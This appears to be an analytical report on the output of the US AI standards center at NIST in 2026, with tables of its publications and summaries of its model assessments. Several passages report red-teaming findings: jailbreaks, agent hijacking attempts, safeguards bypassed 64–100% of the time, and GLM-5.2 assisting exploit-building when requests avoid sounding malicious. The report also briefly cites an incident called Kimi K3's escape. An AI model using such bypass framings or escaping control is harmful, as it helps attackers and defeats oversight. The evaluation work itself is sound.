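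Transformer predicted in July that the center would not leave NIST any time soon. Since then, Democrats have won both the House and the Senate, which improves the prospects for a law that limits White House control. But any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to start again, and Trump could veto it. In August Brad Carson, who now leads a political group that supports AI safety legislation, predicted a major AI law within eight months, or by about the end of April 2027. Bullock was less sure of the timing. He thought nothing might happen for a while, until a frightening incident suddenly made Congress interested in strengthening the center.

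## Testing and publications during the vacancy

Between June 9, when the publication halt became known, and December 5, 2026, the center published at least five documents, three of them assessments of Chinese models. Earlier in the year it had published at least four, including one model assessment. The Associated Press was therefore wrong to report, in a story ABC News carried on November 8, that the center had stopped publishing its research. The center does not seem to have published an assessment of an American model since June, but it does not seem to have published one in the first five months of the year either.

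### The 2026 record

NIST lists the center's news from newest to oldest, but without dates. Most of the dates below come from the documents themselves or from press coverage. The others are rough dates based on each entry's place on the list.

| Date in 2026 | Document or event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| By February 4 | Draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests | Guidance |
| By the end of March | AI 800-3, on the statistics of AI evaluations | Research |
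| By April | AI 800-4, on following AI systems after deployment | Research |
| May 1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Model assessment |
| June 9 | *The press reports the publication halt* | |
| July 17 | GLM-5.2, from Z.ai | Model assessment |
| July 20 | *Fall resigns* | |
| July 23 | Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, with Britain's AI Security Institute | Model assessment |
| September 17 | GLM-5.3, from Z.ai | Model assessment |
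| October or November | Practices for incident readiness and response | Guidance |
| November 24 | Draft SP 2400-801, on measuring uplift | Guidance |

These are minimum figures because NIST's list is incomplete. It leaves out CAISI's November 2025 evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking. It also seems to leave out the AI 800-2 draft, which *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) covered on February 4.

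| Kind | January 1 to June 9 | June 10 to July 20 | July 21 to December 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model assessments | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Research reports | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Guidance | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The numbers are too small for fine comparisons, but they show no collapse after either date. Having a permanent director also made no visible difference. The center published two documents in the three months or so that Burns and Fall led it between them. It published the other seven in the roughly eight months of 2026 when it had no permanent director, a slightly faster rate.

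No research reports, however, have appeared on the list since AI 800-3 and AI 800-4. AI 800-3 dealt with a basic weakness of AI testing, which is that a model's score on a fixed set of questions may not predict how well it will do on similar questions. According to Executive Gov, the report distinguished between these two kinds of accuracy and recommended statistical models that estimate the uncertainty more precisely. AI 800-4 collected findings from workshops and a literature review.

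The center also stopped announcing partnerships, which the table does not count. In the spring it announced its agreement with the General Services Administration, a research agreement with the nonprofit OpenMined and, on May 5, the three testing agreements with developers. No new partnership has appeared on NIST's list since then. This gap began more than two months before Fall left and is consistent with Gold's report for CNN that the White House told the center to stop communicating with the public after the May 5 announcement.

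NIST's other units kept publishing about AI. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST, 2026), a draft dated August 7, covers evaluation methods for different uses of AI. Hamin (2026), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a draft dated November 9, classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to limit the damage. The count excludes both drafts because they are not on the center's list.

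A reader who checked only the center's NIST home page and NIST's general AI news page could easily have concluded that the center had nearly stopped publishing. In November the home page still featured the GLM-5.2 assessment from July as news, although NIST had posted newer ones. The AI news page includes the Kimi K3 assessment but neither of the two on Z.ai's models. The simplest explanation is careless tagging by web staff.

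### A published assessment: DeepSeek V4 Pro

The center tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and published the results on May 1, so this assessment shows what the center could tell the public before the halt. It ran the open-weight model on rented cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings. CAISI (2026) compared the model with three American models on nine benchmarks in five fields.

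| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting a tool in another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience (hard science problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
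| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

The overall rating comes from item response theory, a method for comparing students who have answered exam questions of unequal difficulty. The center treats each model as a student and each task as a question. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the model's chance of solving the task is

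pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. The center chose the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, including older ones. It then put the abilities on a scale where an extra 200 points roughly triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%.

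V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released roughly eight months earlier, so the center's main finding was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own tests had rated V4 Pro higher, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old.

The table helps to explain the disagreement. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics exams and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond, but fell well behind on the hacking puzzles, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The last two use tasks that are not public, so a developer can't train a model on them, deliberately or by accident. Training on leaked questions is one possible reason for the gap. Another is that all four models score at least 90% on the mathematics exams, which leaves little room for a better model to stand out.

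To help keep the evaluation fair, the center chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and checked its setup of the model by reproducing DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. The rating still depends on some debatable choices. The center gives the five fields equal weight, so ARC-AGI-2, the only abstract reasoning test in the table, counts for as much as the three mathematics exams together. It also estimated V4 Pro's score on the hacking puzzles from a sample of the tasks.

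The cost comparison may have been the most useful part for businesses. The center chose GPT-5.4 mini as the American model closest to V4 Pro in ability and price, and compared their costs on tasks that both solved. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. Outsiders could learn that V4 Pro was good value but weaker than DeepSeek's own figures suggested, particularly at long programming and hacking tasks.

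The assessment doesn't report how well V4 Pro resists hijacking, whether it refuses dangerous requests or whether it repeats Chinese government propaganda. The center's 2025 study of DeepSeek's models covered security and censorship, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Khanna complained in August about missing propaganda results, but the center had already left them out on May 1, when it had a director and before officials imposed the halt. Neither the halt nor the vacancy can therefore explain why the omission began.

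### GLM-5.2: an assessment after the halt

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the halt became known. The center finished its assessment of the model on July 8, and NIST posted it on July 17 (CAISI, 2026). Fall was still the director then and resigned three days later.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is longer and broader than the V4 Pro assessment. It rates GLM-5.2 as probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, about level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025. That would put it about six months behind the American frontier, compared with eight for V4 Pro. But the smaller gap may not mean that China was catching up, because the center had dropped from its results the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, on which V4 Pro did badly.

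The center tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a plainly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when the testers added a publicly known jailbreak. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working exploits step by step with no openly malicious purpose. Its safeguards seem to depend more on whether a request sounds malicious than on the harm the work could do. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models the center tested.

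GLM-5.2 did better on agent security. In the center's simulated office, none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it. Against the center's automated attacks, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. These results describe the model as Z.ai released it, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove its refusals.

The center also published results for American models for comparison with GLM-5.2. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview reached 57% of the benchmark's markers of progress, compared with 41% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 38% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. On the hacking puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored highest with 71%, and Mythos Preview scored 66%.

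These figures are surprising in a document published during the halt, given the government's alarm about Mythos. Officials were evidently willing to release some findings about American models, at least for comparison with a Chinese one.

NIST posted two more assessments of Chinese models by mid-September, so it is more likely that officials exempted such models in general than that they made a separate exception for each report. A general exemption would also fit the AI Action Plan.

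### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. The American center and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly tested the model's hacking abilities and published preliminary results on July 23, three days after Fall resigned. This gave defenders a few days' warning before anyone could download the model. Fall left between the model's release and the publication of the results, so the two bodies must have done part of the work under him and part under Raman.

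UK AISI / CAISI (2026) ran two main tests. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly more than in the center's earlier assessment. But Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, which is the most serious result an exploit can have. The strongest models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks.

The other test, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and between steps 28 and 29 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best models did so in six or seven.

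The evaluators concluded that Kimi K3 could attack a small, poorly defended network by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. They cautioned that the simulated network has no defenders, no penalty for noisy behavior that would set off alarms in a real company, and a route that its designers deliberately included. They also could run only some of their usual tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted.

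The center published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, after Z.ai released the model on August 14. It is the only assessment the center must have done entirely during the vacancy. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the center ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. Fasano and his co-authors work at Anthropic, and their tests examined the safeguards more closely. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's protections between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so a government test of the same question would have carried more weight.

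The speed of these assessments is another rough indicator of the vacancy's effect. The center published its assessment 31 days after the model's release for GLM-5.2, 7 days for Kimi K3 and 34 days for GLM-5.3. The Kimi K3 assessment was narrower and explicitly preliminary, so the fair comparison is between Z.ai's two GLM models, where the difference was three days.

NIST had added no further model assessments to its list by early December, eleven weeks after the one on GLM-5.3. A gap of that length is not unusual for the center. More than five months passed between its testing of Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and its publication on V4 Pro in May.

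### Guidance in the autumn

The center published two pieces of guidance in the autumn, both under its new name. The practices for incident readiness and response appeared between the renaming at the end of September and November 24. They cover incidents while a developer is training or evaluating a model, before any customer uses it. Khanna had raised this kind of problem in August, citing Kimi K3's escape as an example.

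The other document is a draft on measuring uplift, the difference AI makes to what people can do. In a typical uplift study, two groups do the same task, only one group uses AI, and researchers compare the results. This can show whether a model helps people, which a benchmark cannot. A model may score well on a biology exam without helping a novice in a laboratory, or score modestly and still help a great deal by catching mistakes. The method also works for office tasks, and the center's Applied Systems team already uses it to measure productivity.

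NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft, SP 2400-801, on November 24 and asked for public comments by February 22, 2027. The draft is meant to get evaluators to use sound and consistent methods, as is AI 800-2, the guidance on benchmark tests for which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments in the spring. The center could evidently still start a long public consultation four months into the vacancy.

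Neither document describes a particular model's capabilities, so neither conflicts with a halt on model assessments. But they are evidence against the broader claim that the center may not publish any research. They also suggest that the White House had relaxed its reported instruction to stop communicating with the public, since a request for comments is a form of public communication.

### Evidence of testing the public does not see

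The center's reports on Chinese models contain the best evidence that it was still testing American ones. For the capability tests in the GLM-5.2 assessment, the center used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without system-level safeguards, the filters developers place around a model to block dangerous requests. The public versions have these filters on, so Anthropic and OpenAI must have given the center special access before July 8, as their voluntary agreements provide. The Kimi K3 evaluation also used American models without these safeguards.

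This shows that the agreements worked in practice after the May 5 web page disappeared, at least for the two companies that had signed in 2024. It provides no evidence about Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI. It also does not prove that the center tested any of these models before release, because all of them were already in use when the report came out.

There is less evidence for the months after Fall left. NIST states on the center's careers page that leading companies work with the center to evaluate their most capable models before deployment. But NIST created the page in February and may have done little more than replace "AI" with "SI" when it updated the page on September 30. In October, Reuters reported that the center has a role in the administration's secret testing framework, but the report does not establish which models the center has tested.

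Companies could settle the question by describing the center's work in the cards they publish with new models, but the cards Transformer looked at in July listed no vulnerabilities that the center had found. Anthropic did say that summer that the center's researchers had tested its safeguards. In September, Fasano and colleagues cited the center's published work on GLM-5.3. The citation shows a leading developer using the center's public findings to support its own, but it adds no evidence about secret tests.

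Even before the halt, the center did not publish most of its testing. NIST said in May that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, and only a handful had produced a public report. The most recent joint pre-deployment test on NIST's list dates from when the center was still called the AI Safety Institute. The institute's only agreements then were with OpenAI and Anthropic, so the model almost certainly came from one of them. By June 2026 the center had therefore apparently gone at least a year without publishing a full assessment of an American model.

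### Staff and hiring

Three people are publicly known to have left the small staff in 2026: Burns in April, Fall on July 20, and Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, between mid-July and late August. No public account connects Christiano's exit with Fall's. No names or dates are public for any other departures, or for the three officials the White House planned to take.

Losing Christiano, the head of AI safety, probably affected the center's technical work more than losing Fall, who was a manager. The center still published the GLM-5.3 assessment within weeks of Christiano's exit, perhaps because the Cyber team could do most of that work without him. His absence may have done more harm to work the center does not publish, such as advising developers on unreleased models.

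According to the center's careers page, last updated on September 30 when the center's name changed, none of its six teams was hiring. The vacancy may be the reason, since a center without a permanent head might put off recruiting, but hiring could have stopped earlier, including under Fall. The center might also have filled its positions or run out of money for new ones. The only opportunity on the page is a fellowship program run by the National Academies, in which the Applied Systems team takes part, with rounds in February and August.

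### What explains the gaps?

The vacancy is the weakest of the three likely explanations, because the center's output did not drop after July 20. The center published four documents in the following four and a half months, as many as in the five months before the halt. The research reports and partnership announcements had already stopped by early May.

The vacancy may have narrowed the range of subjects tested. The GLM-5.2 assessment covered general ability, hacking, agent security and safeguards, including those for biology. The two assessments published since Fall left deal with cyber capabilities. A full-time director might have insisted on broader tests, but Kimi K3's hosting explains much of the narrowness of its assessment, which leaves only the GLM-5.3 assessment as evidence. The administration was also worried mostly about cybersecurity in 2026, which would have pushed any director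 toward that subject.

The June order and the halt that came with it fit the dates somewhat better. They best explain why the center published no separate report on Mythos, even though by July 8 it had test results it could have used for one. The earlier instruction to stop communicating with the public, which Gold's sources also linked to the coming order, fits the end of the partnership announcements in May. But the center had not usually published on American models, so the halt may have prevented a new practice more than it ended an existing one. How much harm the halt did depends on what the center would have published about the far more dangerous models of 2026, which nobody outside the government knows.

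A shortage of money and staff can't explain a sudden change in June or July, because the center was short of both all year, and its funds grew in 2026 with the federal technology loan. The shortage better explains the publications that never appeared. In May the center promised a detailed description of PortBench "in the future" and a fuller account of its rating method "in the near future". Neither seems to have come out by December. Papers about methods would not reveal what a dangerous model can do, so the halt need not have blocked them, and the center had published such papers before without a permanent director. Its staff of about 30 also produced three assessments of Chinese models in two months, and may not have had time to write them.
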